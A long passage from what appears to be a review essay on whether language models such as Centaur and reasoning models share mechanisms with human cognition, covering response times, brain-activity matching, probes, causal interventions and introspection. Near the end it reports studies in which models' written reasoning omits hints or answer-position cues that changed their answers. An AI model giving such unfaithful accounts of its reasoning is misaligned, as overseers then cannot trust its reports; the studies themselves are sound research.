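Talking could change how people think, so Wurgaft and colleagues compared the talkers with 60 people who played in silence. The talkers took 125 seconds per problem against 118 for the silent group, and solved 49 per cent of the problems against 53, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But problems that took one group longer also tended to take the other longer, and the correlation between the groups' average times was 0.95. By the relative-difficulty criterion, this suggests that talking slowed the search without changing it much.

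The Game of 24 is also a popular test for language models, so the same coding could show whether a model that fails a problem overlooked division, as people often do, or tried it and made a mistake.

### Whether reasoning models work longest where people do

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of tokens they write is more like a response time than anything Centaur has.

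In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text with people's response times on seven tasks, including arithmetic and logic. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the average correlation within a task was 0.57, and the correlation between the tasks' averages was 0.97. De Varda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 across the individual problems from all the tasks.

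The correlation of 0.57 is more informative than the higher ones because it is calculated across problems of the same kind. It means that the length of the model's text accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people take. The 0.97 is based on only seven pairs of averages, and the 0.92 is high largely because the tasks differ so much: some are short sums and others are long puzzles.

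Some of that could come from problem length, since people take more time to read a longer problem and a model may write more about it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that ask for the best explanation. Problem length had a correlation of 0.669 with people's response times, so the study removed the part of both the response times and the token counts that length could predict, then compared what was left. The relationship remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

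Vankov and colleagues doubt that writing out its reasoning helps the model as thinking time helps people. If it did, they argue, writing more should improve the model's answers and writing less should harm them. They varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition they removed the reasoning text entirely. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six. They suggest that the model learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and so writes more on harder problems without needing to.

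Most of those conditions were a weak test. Hu and Wang found that the low, medium and high effort settings barely changed how much the model wrote about arithmetic, so they could hardly have changed its accuracy by making it write more or less. The condition without any text is a stronger test. If the model usually finds the answer without writing down its steps, the length of those steps doesn't measure the work it needed.

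Hu and Wang nevertheless found that the length of what the models wrote tracked small differences in difficulty. People took reliably longer on sums that require carrying a one, such as 27 + 15, than on sums that don't, such as 23 + 14, but only when the sums were in digits rather than words. The length of GPT-OSS-120B's writing showed the same pattern. Across several such contrasts in arithmetic, two models wrote more about the harder kind of sum in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count exaggerates the evidence, because it includes each comparison at three effort settings that hardly differed, but it still makes it unlikely that the models just pad every answer by the same amount.

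Hu and Wang also cite a result that counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. When developers train a student model to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions, the student's average correlation with human times is only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for its teacher. If the correlation came from copying the length of examples, training by imitation should have preserved it. The student may just imitate poorly, but so far it seems more probable that the correlation comes from the teacher's own training, which rewarded correct answers.

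People and models can match in this way without sharing a procedure. Marin Dujmović made this point in another letter by comparing a bird with a car, which both take longer to travel further even though they move differently. Similarly, a problem that needs more intermediate results will take more work by almost any method. In their replies to critics, de Varda and colleagues defended the match at what they call the rational level, which concerns the demands of the problem. They did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm. Their result is therefore evidence that people and models respond to similar demands, which is a weaker claim than Pylyshyn's strong equivalence.

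To control for the demands of the problem, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. As in the earlier work, both people and the five reasoning models took longer on harder problems. But on any given problem, the models wrote more when they got it wrong, whereas people spent less time. Two systems can therefore take longer on the same problems and still differ in what they do when they are failing.

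The human half of that pattern may depend on the task. In the Game of 24, people tried more operations on the problems they failed, but each trial ended only when they found a solution or three minutes had passed. People who can answer whenever they like may fail quickly because they guess or give up early. To find out whether people and models differ in when they stop, researchers would have to give both the same opportunity to give up.

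## Looking inside the model

Researchers can record every number that Centaur computes while making a forecast, change any of them, and run the model again, which nobody can do with a person. A model's internal states are therefore the most direct evidence of how it works. Among the methods for studying these states, finding a match with brain recordings proves the least, while changing a state and seeing whether the forecast changes proves the most.

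### Matching brain recordings

Each of Centaur's layers updates a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. Binz and colleagues used these lists to predict brain activity in 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task in a scanner. They took the lists from before each choice and after each outcome, fitted a regression for each person and brain region on two blocks of scanning, and tested it on a third.

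The correlation between predicted and measured activity peaked at about 0.37, which accounts for roughly 14 per cent of the variation. Centaur's states predicted this activity better than Llama's at every layer compared (p ≤ 0.001), and much better than those of a conventional cognitive model.

The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may just reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. Any model that could forecast the key press, by whatever method, should predict some of the activity there. Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama did in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, where the original brain study had found responses to unexpected rewards. That is more interesting, but a model can track rewards differently from the brain.

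In the second analysis, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. Pooled across layers, Centaur's correlation with activity in the brain's language network was 0.007 higher than Llama's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013, P = 0.045), but the difference was not significant at any single layer. The analysis mainly checked whether training on psychology experiments had damaged the model's match to brain activity in an unrelated setting. The result suggests it had not, but a gain this small is hardly evidence that the training made Centaur more like a brain.

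### The LAPITHS study

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo and colleagues criticise what they call the "ascription fallacy", which is assuming that an AI system has the same mechanisms as people because it performs as they do, and then explaining its behaviour with a theory of the human mind. They don't think similar mechanisms are sufficient for cognition either, so they rate models on both mechanisms and performance.

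Their rating system, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, has three parts. Applied to Centaur on the two-step task, it gives these scores out of 1:

| Part of the grid | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: does it have the mechanisms that theories attribute to people? | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Generality: how many kinds of ability does it cover? | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Performance match: does it perform and err as people do? | 0.25 | 0.96 |
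| Overall | | 0.42 |

For structure, they list four mechanisms: learning step by step from feedback, planning based on where each ship usually goes, keeping information in mind until the outcome, and having a limited memory. They credit Centaur only with keeping information in mind. Changing the weights by 30 per cent gives overall scores between 0.32 and 0.51, so the low rating doesn't depend on the exact weights.

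It depends much more on how they award the marks. They give Centaur no marks for learning because its parameters stay fixed during a session, although feedback in the transcript can change its later forecasts. They give it none for planning because it has no explicit planning mechanism, but they did not examine its internal states to see whether it had developed one. The standard learning model for this task would score about 0.83 on structure because it has three of the four mechanisms by design. This part of the grid therefore measures how closely a model follows the accepted theory, and is only as reliable as that theory.

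A stranger flaw in the performance score is that it penalises Centaur for predicting people better than a specialised model fitted to them. The grid uses the specialised model's loss, 0.58, in place of a human baseline and deducts marks for any difference from it, higher or lower, so Centaur is marked down for its loss of 0.51.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models could match Centaur's forecasts without training on human choices. They gave five models instructions for the two-step task and a file to consult. The models' losses ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Centaur's 0.51. Llama 4 Maverick's loss was not significantly different from Centaur's (p ≈ 0.095).

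But besides describing the task, the file listed, for each trial, which aliens would give treasure if the player chose them. Centaur's input includes only the outcomes of choices already made. When the researchers withheld the current trial's rewards, the loss rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing.

The probabilities are also doubtful. The researchers estimated them by requesting each choice 150 times, at a setting where a model should always give its most probable answer. The variation they counted therefore came from irregularities between runs, and may have little to do with the probabilities the model assigned. They also warn against treating the comparison with Centaur as like for like. The experiment doesn't show that a description of the task is enough to match Centaur, but their argument that a good fit doesn't reveal the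 mechanism doesn't depend on that result.

Their brain experiment has a similar problem. They had the models write down a predicted activity level for each of 14 brain regions after every choice, but did not examine the models' internal states. The average correlation between these profiles and people's was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

These figures are far higher than Centaur's 0.37, but they measure correlation across regions, while Centaur's measures how well its states track the rise and fall of activity within each region. Some regions, such as those for vision, are nearly always more active than others in this task, so profiles from different choices can look alike. The prompt included two sample profiles from different choices, and the correlation between them is 0.89. A model that copied the first as its prediction for the second would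 therefore have scored 0.89. Repeating a fixed profile would not raise Centaur's figure. Da Pelo and colleagues say that the two figures are not comparable and that copying may explain part of the match. Their result is a reason to be cautious about correlations across regions, but the activity in the motor cortex is a better reason to doubt Centaur's own result.

### Information that a model may not use

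A probe is a simple statistical model, usually linear, that researchers train to recover some quantity from another model's internal states. If a probe can recover the best expert's rating from Centaur's states, those states contain the rating. This would be unsurprising, because Centaur has just processed a text that includes all the ratings, and it would not show that the rating affects the forecast.

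Probes can seem to find several strategies in the same model states. If linear probes can recover each rating accurately, they can also recover any weighted sum of the ratings, including the number of approvals, the total weighted by accuracy, and the total with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The model may use only one of these totals, or none.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue more generally that when a probe could recover many different descriptions of a situation, it cannot show which one the model uses. A failed probe isn't conclusive either. In earlier work on the board game Othello, results depended on whether the probes looked for the ordinary board or for one with the colours reversed according to whose turn it was.

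### Copying a state from one problem into another

Researchers have to change a state to find out whether a model uses it. Suppose we think a certain state in Centaur holds the best expert's two ratings. Centaur is predicting a choice between A = 1001 and B = 0111, where the best expert approves only of A. We also run Centaur on a problem where the best expert approves only of B, copy the state from that run into the first one, and let the calculation continue.

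If the hypothesis is right, Centaur should now forecast as if the first problem had been A = 0001 and B = 1111. Whether this changes the forecast depends on the strategy that Centaur attributes to the shopper:

| Strategy in the forecast | A = 1001, B = 0111 | A = 1000, B = 0011 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best expert who distinguishes them | A becomes B | A becomes B |
| Weight the ratings | Stays B | A becomes B |
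| Count the ratings | Stays B | Stays B |

The forecasts that stay the same matter as much as those that change, because forecasts might also change where they shouldn't if copying the state merely disrupted the model. It also isn't enough for the hypothesis to be right most of the time. If we drew all the ratings at random, left out ties and assumed that shoppers follow the best expert, copying a state that had no effect would still give the expected answer 62 per cent of the time.

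Rewriting the ratings in the text should produce the same changes, so this experiment mainly shows where Centaur stores the information. But copying states can also distinguish between procedures that always lead to the same choice. For example, one procedure compares the products' weighted totals, using the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, while another compares the products one expert at a time, starting with the best expert.

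Say we have found a state that might hold either product A's total or the best expert's verdict. In the first problem, A = 1001 has a total of 9 and B = 0111 has a total of 7, so both procedures lead to A. We then replace the state with the one from a second problem, where A = 1100 and B = 1000. If the state holds A's total, the model compares the new total of 12 with 7 and still chooses A. If it holds the best expert's verdict, that verdict is now a tie, because the expert approved of both products in the second problem. The model then has to use the second expert's verdict from the first problem, which favours B. The model's forecast after the swap therefore shows which procedure it is using, which is the kind of evidence that strong equivalence requires.

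### How much freedom a match allows

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this kind of experiment into a general theory, beginning with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be using, pairs each of its variables with part of the network, and makes the same swaps in both. If their outputs always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's parts.

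Networks often spread a variable across many numbers, so the researchers later used training to search for the combination that represents it. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether an amount of money lay between two prices. Alpaca's internal states matched an algorithm that checks the lower and upper limits separately and then combines the results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to many other ways of studying networks.

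The search also creates the most serious problem for the theory. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may use an arbitrarily complicated translation between them. They also found a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and models with random parameters that could not do the task. Anderson's argument about mental images depended on a similar freedom to translate between kinds of representation.

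One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. That excludes the absurd matches, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple form. Even then, more than one algorithm may fit, as Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). To claim that Centaur follows the best expert, a researcher should therefore choose the translation on one set of problems, test it on others, and search just as thoroughly for translations that fit the rival strategies. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard also connect these questions to how well an account generalises and predicts.

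### Learning signals in a language model

Can Demircan and colleagues used interventions to look for a mechanism from theories of human learning. Their study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), tested Llama 3 70B on three tasks, including the two-step task. Llama 3 70B is closely related to the model from which Centaur was made.

In temporal-difference learning, a learner corrects its estimates whenever things turn out better or worse than expected, even before any reward arrives:

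error = reward + value of the new situation − value expected beforehand

Suppose a player values a spaceship at 0.5, and it lands on a planet that she values at 0.7. She has found no treasure yet, but the error is already 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so she should raise her estimate of the ship. (Many versions of the formula also count future value for slightly less than immediate value.)

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find such errors inside Llama. This second network rewrites the model's states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features closely tracked temporal-difference errors. Changing these features also changed Llama's later estimates of errors and values, so the features were part of the calculation and not just correlated with it.

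Llama had learned only to predict text, which shows that such training can produce something like a mechanism from psychology. The result also undermines rating a model's mechanisms from its design alone, as the LAPITHS grid does. Similar features in Centaur are now plausible, but someone would have to test it to find out. Binz and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as a promising way to study it.

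### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Another approach is to give a model a new task and see what it carries over from the old one. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The model predicted the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Under Newton's law, the force on a planet depends on its mass, the sun's mass and the distance between them. If the model had learned to predict orbits by using these quantities, a little more training should have taught it to predict the force. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it on a small share of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

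Vafa and colleagues then trained the orbit model to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. They conclude that the orbit model relied on a patchwork of rules that worked for particular cases.

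Their general method, the inductive bias probe, doesn't require a formula. In Othello, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give each board a random label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games, and examine the labels it predicts for others. They repeat this with many sets of random labels. A model that represents games by their boards should nearly always give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and often give different labels to games that don't.

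A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without that training scored 0.71. Yet the trained models' most probable move was legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. The models seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, so it had learned little beyond what it needed for prediction.

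Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show that the failure with orbits was avoidable. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. A probe showed that it had learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model continuous coordinates and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up.

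Their model then learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's whole path, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions, measured a short time apart, are enough to predict the next one, so the restriction built a correct assumption about the physics into the model. The design of a predictor can therefore determine whether it learns a mechanism, but here the researchers knew which design to try because they already knew the law.

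### Applying the method to shoppers

The same method could test what Centaur has learned about a shopper who follows the best expert. On this account, what matters about a problem is which expert decides it, so problems with the same deciding expert are alike. If Centaur is using a weighted total instead, problems are alike when the products' totals differ by the same amount:

| Problem | Deciding expert | Weighted total, A minus B |
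|---|---|---|
| A = 1001, B = 0111 | First | −0.1 |
| A = 1110, B = 0000 | First | 0.9 |
| A = 0010, B = 0100 | Second | −0.1 |

A researcher could give each deciding expert a random label, train Centaur briefly on a few labelled problems, and see how it labels the rest. If it treats the first two problems alike, it has probably grouped them by deciding expert, whereas if it treats the first and third alike, it is more likely to be using weighted totals. She would need to repeat this with many sets of labels, because Centaur might learn one set through some accidental feature. She would also need to try labels based on the weighted totals, to check that neither grouping is easier to learn.

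Centaur might forecast almost perfectly, as the orbit model did, without grouping the problems in either way, because many narrow rules together could cover nearly all of them.

### No known original

Researchers know what a model should learn about planets and board games. The method used by Vafa and colleagues depends on this knowledge, because it compares a model with a specified account of how the world works. Psychologists have no such account of how a person chooses between products, only several hypotheses, and different people may fit different ones.

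A successful experiment on Centaur's states would show that Centaur follows one of these strategies when it makes a forecast, but not that people do. For example, if Centaur used the priority heuristic to predict choices between gambles, this would not outweigh the records of which boxes people open, which count against that heuristic. If a model failed to match the best current theory, the model might differ from people, or the theory might be wrong about them.

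Researchers can't copy states between people's brains, but they can interfere with people's thinking in cruder ways. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* cites evidence that people plan less in the two-step task when something else occupies their working memory. If researchers found the states that Centaur uses to forecast planning, they could weaken them and check whether its forecasts change as people's choices do when their working memory is occupied. A match would be better evidence of a shared process than a correlation with brain activity, because it would show that disruption affects the model and people in similar ways.

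## Asking for reasons and checking them

Asking a language model for reasons is much easier than intervening on its internal states, which takes full access to the model and a lot of work. A researcher can ask why a shopper chose product A, or why the model itself recommended A. The first answer is about the shopper and the second is about the model, so they need different evidence. Neither is reliable on its own, because a model, like a person, can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason had any influence.

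### People who explain what didn't happen

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

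Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own judgements by working out which causes would be plausible, not by observing the actual causes. They use the same theories they would use to explain a stranger's judgements. For example, people find a stocking's knit a plausible reason for preferring it, but not its position on a table.

Their best evidence is a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long job application. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their judgements. A second group, the observers, never saw the application and only guessed how such details would affect them. The correlations were as follows:

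| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were right about what affected their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers (a correlation of 0.98). On the other three judgements, both groups gave much the same wrong answers. Each correlation is based on only five details, so it is imprecise, and critics have since disputed the statistics. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the two researchers were often wrong themselves about which details would have an effect.

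Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people explained choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in no more than 26 per cent by any measure of detection.

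Some participants gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice. For example, some who had chosen a blonde cited the dark hair of the woman in the switched photograph. Others gave reasons that fitted only the photograph they had originally chosen. Independent raters found the reasons for switched photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

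This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can make up a confident, detailed reason on the spot. It doesn't show that their ordinary explanations are false, since normally no one else switches what they chose.

### What people can report accurately

People do much better when someone asks how much they cared about the things they were comparing. For Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. They also reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices and compared the results with these reports:

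| Choices | Correlation of reported and fitted weights | Same, without people who used one attribute | Reported the right method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, first study | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, second study | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

Guessing would have given the right method about 17 per cent of the time. Most people still got it wrong, so they may know which considerations mattered to them better than they know how they combined those considerations.

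Morris and colleagues also recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and was paid more for describing more accurately how that person had decided. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This counts against the claim that people know no more about their own choices than an onlooker does. The results also surprised specialists, because 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

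Both sets of results could be right. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and asked only about attributes that anyone would consider sensible reasons for a choice. A person may know how much she cares about the kitchen without knowing that she favours whichever home is on the right.

Some contrary evidence comes from a student thesis on food choices (Farber, 2026). Only 12.9 per cent of its 471 participants ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11.1 per cent expected from picking one of the nine attributes at random. But each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, so part of the mismatch may come from errors in measuring what people valued.

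### Learning the explanation without the cause

Language models learn from text full of people's explanations. If someone asked a model why a customer preferred the stockings on the right, it would probably mention the knit or the sheerness, as a customer might. Its answer would match people's stated reasons because it had learned how people explain purchases, but it would still be wrong about the cause.

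Such a match can be misleading. In the job application study, the observers' guesses about liking had a correlation of 0.89 with the readers' own explanations, although neither group knew what had actually affected the readers. A model that gave the observers' answers would score just as well against the readers' stated reasons. If a reason has to be a cause, as Davidson argued, researchers have to test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing what happens.

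### Turning a reason into a test

Say a shopper sees product A, rated 1001, on the left and product B, rated 0111, on the right. She chooses B and says that more experts liked it. A researcher can check this in three steps:

1. Turn the reason into a rule. Here, the rule is to choose the product with more approvals.
2. Work out what the rule implies for a diagnostic problem, such as 1000 against 0011. She should prefer 0011, even when it is on the left.
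3. Remove the consideration she cited and leave everything else alone. If the second expert no longer approves of B, both products have two approvals, so she should choose B less often than before.

If she still takes B nearly every time, her choice did not depend on the number of approvals. Swapping the products' positions might show that she favours whichever one is on the right.

A choice that stays the same is not conclusive, however, because the person may now be making it for a different reason. If she also likes B's brand, she might choose B for that reason once the approvals are equal. The researcher should therefore repeat the test on problems where the brand favours the other product. Some explanations, such as "It seemed better overall", can't be tested until the person makes them more specific, because they are compatible with any choice.

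Nisbett and Wilson ran a version of the third step on people. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some students, the researchers removed a passage describing the baby's messy crib. This had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

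A researcher checks a model's explanation of a person by changing the problem the person receives, and its explanation of itself by changing the model's input. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model might correctly report that a shopper counts approvals but base its own forecasts on which key the shopper usually presses.

### Training a model to explain risky choices

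Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a language model to write an explanation before each forecast. They used a large dataset of choices between gambles, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 12 answers to each training problem. Each answer contained some reasoning and then a prediction of how many people would take each option, and earned a reward for accuracy:

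reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71 per cent of people chose option B, an answer that predicted 60 per cent earned a reward of 0.89. Training then made the answers that scored above the average of the 12 more likely. Correct formatting also earned a small reward. Nobody told the model which reasons to give, so its reasoning could increase the accuracy reward only by leading to a more accurate prediction.

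The trained model had a mean squared error of 0.0148, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The same model trained in Centaur's way, without reasoning, had an error of 0.0155, which was not significantly different. Writing explanations therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it wasn't necessary for accurate forecasts. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, did almost as well when trained on direct answers (0.0163) but much worse when trained with reasoning (0.0526).

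To find out whether the reasoning contributed to the forecasts, Zhu and colleagues removed the final prediction from each answer and had a different model finish it. They swapped reasoning in this way between the original Qwen model and the trained one, with the following errors:

| Model making the prediction | Using its own reasoning | Using the other's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
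| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The untrained model gained 88 per cent of the improvement from training when it was simply given the trained model's reasoning. The trained model lost all of that improvement when it had to use the untrained model's reasoning. The reasoning text therefore has a large effect on the forecast.

It is less clear that the stated reasons have this effect. The reasoning often ends with an overall judgement of what people will choose, so it may pass on the answer as well as the reasons for it. A stricter test would remove or reverse one reason, such as people's dislike of risk, and check whether the forecast changed accordingly.

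Even if the stated reasons drive the model's forecasts, they may not be people's reasons. Zhu and colleagues tested this indirectly with an artificial dataset in which only the number of possible outcomes affected choices. When one gamble had one outcome and the other had two, two thirds of the invented people chose the simpler one, whatever the prizes. The model learned to predict these choices with an average error of about 3 percentage points. But complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the reasons it gave, so it still cited several irrelevant reasons more often.

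Zhu and colleagues think the prompt was partly responsible, because it included an instruction to answer as a psychological theorist. They reasonably take the rise as evidence that the explanations adapt to the data. But the result also shows that a model can predict choices almost perfectly even when most of its explanations for them are wrong.

This weakens what Zhu and colleagues infer from the human data. They suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice, because the model's explanations of human choices most often mentioned average payoffs and risk aversion. But its explanations also kept mentioning risk aversion when they trained it on artificial choosers who always took the higher average payoff. In a small survey, 20 volunteers found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the original model's in 61.5 per cent of comparisons. But reasons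 can sound reasonable without being the real ones, as people's reasons for choosing stockings presumably did.

### Whether a model can describe its own weights

Researchers can check a model's account of itself more directly if they create the causes of its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess his preferences from common sense.

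Afterwards, the models made new choices as each character, from which the researchers estimated the weights they were using. In separate conversations, where they couldn't see any of those choices, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. These are the correlations between the reported and estimated weights:

| Training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −0.01 |
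| The characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models' reports therefore contained information about what drove their choices, and training made them about as accurate as people's. But the models' reports were still far from complete, since a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe him correctly. For example, the models might have stored the fact that he likes low ceilings and used it both to choose and to report. Their reports would then be accurate even if they had no general ability to observe how they decide.

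Training in reporting also helped with new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because such preferences probably follow common sense, so a model could improve by guessing better. The study covers only the weights, and a model could report all five weights correctly but combine them differently from how it says it does.

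### What written reasoning leaves out

A model that can report a cause of its answer when asked may not mention it in its ordinary reasoning. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to plant a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it.

Nisbett and Wilson had done this with people. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent, but students almost never mentioned them as a reason. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. For each of eight words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number affected. The results ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words far more students reported an influence than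 were estimated to have been affected.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations, much like those of the people choosing stockings, did not mention its position.

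*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to a question and selected cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. In most of those cases, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. This test can be more precise than the one on people because researchers can run the same model on the same question with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many people the word pairs had affected.

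These results are compatible with the swapping experiment. A hint could influence which arguments a model writes down, and those arguments could then determine its answer. The written reasoning would help cause the answer but still omit the hint.

They are also compatible with Plunkett and colleagues' results, because a model can leave out something it is able to report. Plunkett and colleagues told the models which attributes to describe, but in ordinary use people may not think to ask about the first option or a hint.

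### Moral verdicts and moral reasons

A person may accept a model's moral advice because its past verdicts seemed right. But if the model reached those verdicts for irrelevant reasons, it may give badly wrong advice when the case changes. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence also requires basing them on morally relevant considerations.

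An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the team works, uses the example of allocating organ transplants. It quotes the team's view that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This makes sense because nobody can check in advance a model's decision about every future patient.

Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Suppose a model ranks one patient ahead of another and gives her more urgent need as the reason. In a confirmatory test, researchers could make the other patient's need the more urgent one, which should reverse the ranking. In an adversarial test, they could change the patients' names or list them in a different order, which should not affect the ranking.

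When Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios to change their meaning, the models' ratings changed too little. Other researchers have got models to reverse their verdicts by rewording scenarios without changing the moral content.

A model must also be able to find the relevant considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who were not experts in ethics. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than people on ethical cases from published datasets, and GPT-4o scored higher on four of the five measures. But when the researchers wrote new cases that placed the relevant details among irrelevant ones, without morally loaded language, several models did significantly worse than people.

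Standard cases may therefore include part of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do. A scenario about cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" already includes the objection to the action, whereas in a real situation someone has to notice the humiliation.

In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2026) evaluate the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome. They found that models' results in mathematics, coding and science didn't predict how well they reasoned about morality. But a model can write an excellent moral argument and reach its verdict in some other way. A high score for reasoning is good evidence of competence only if changing the considerations in the argument changes the verdict.

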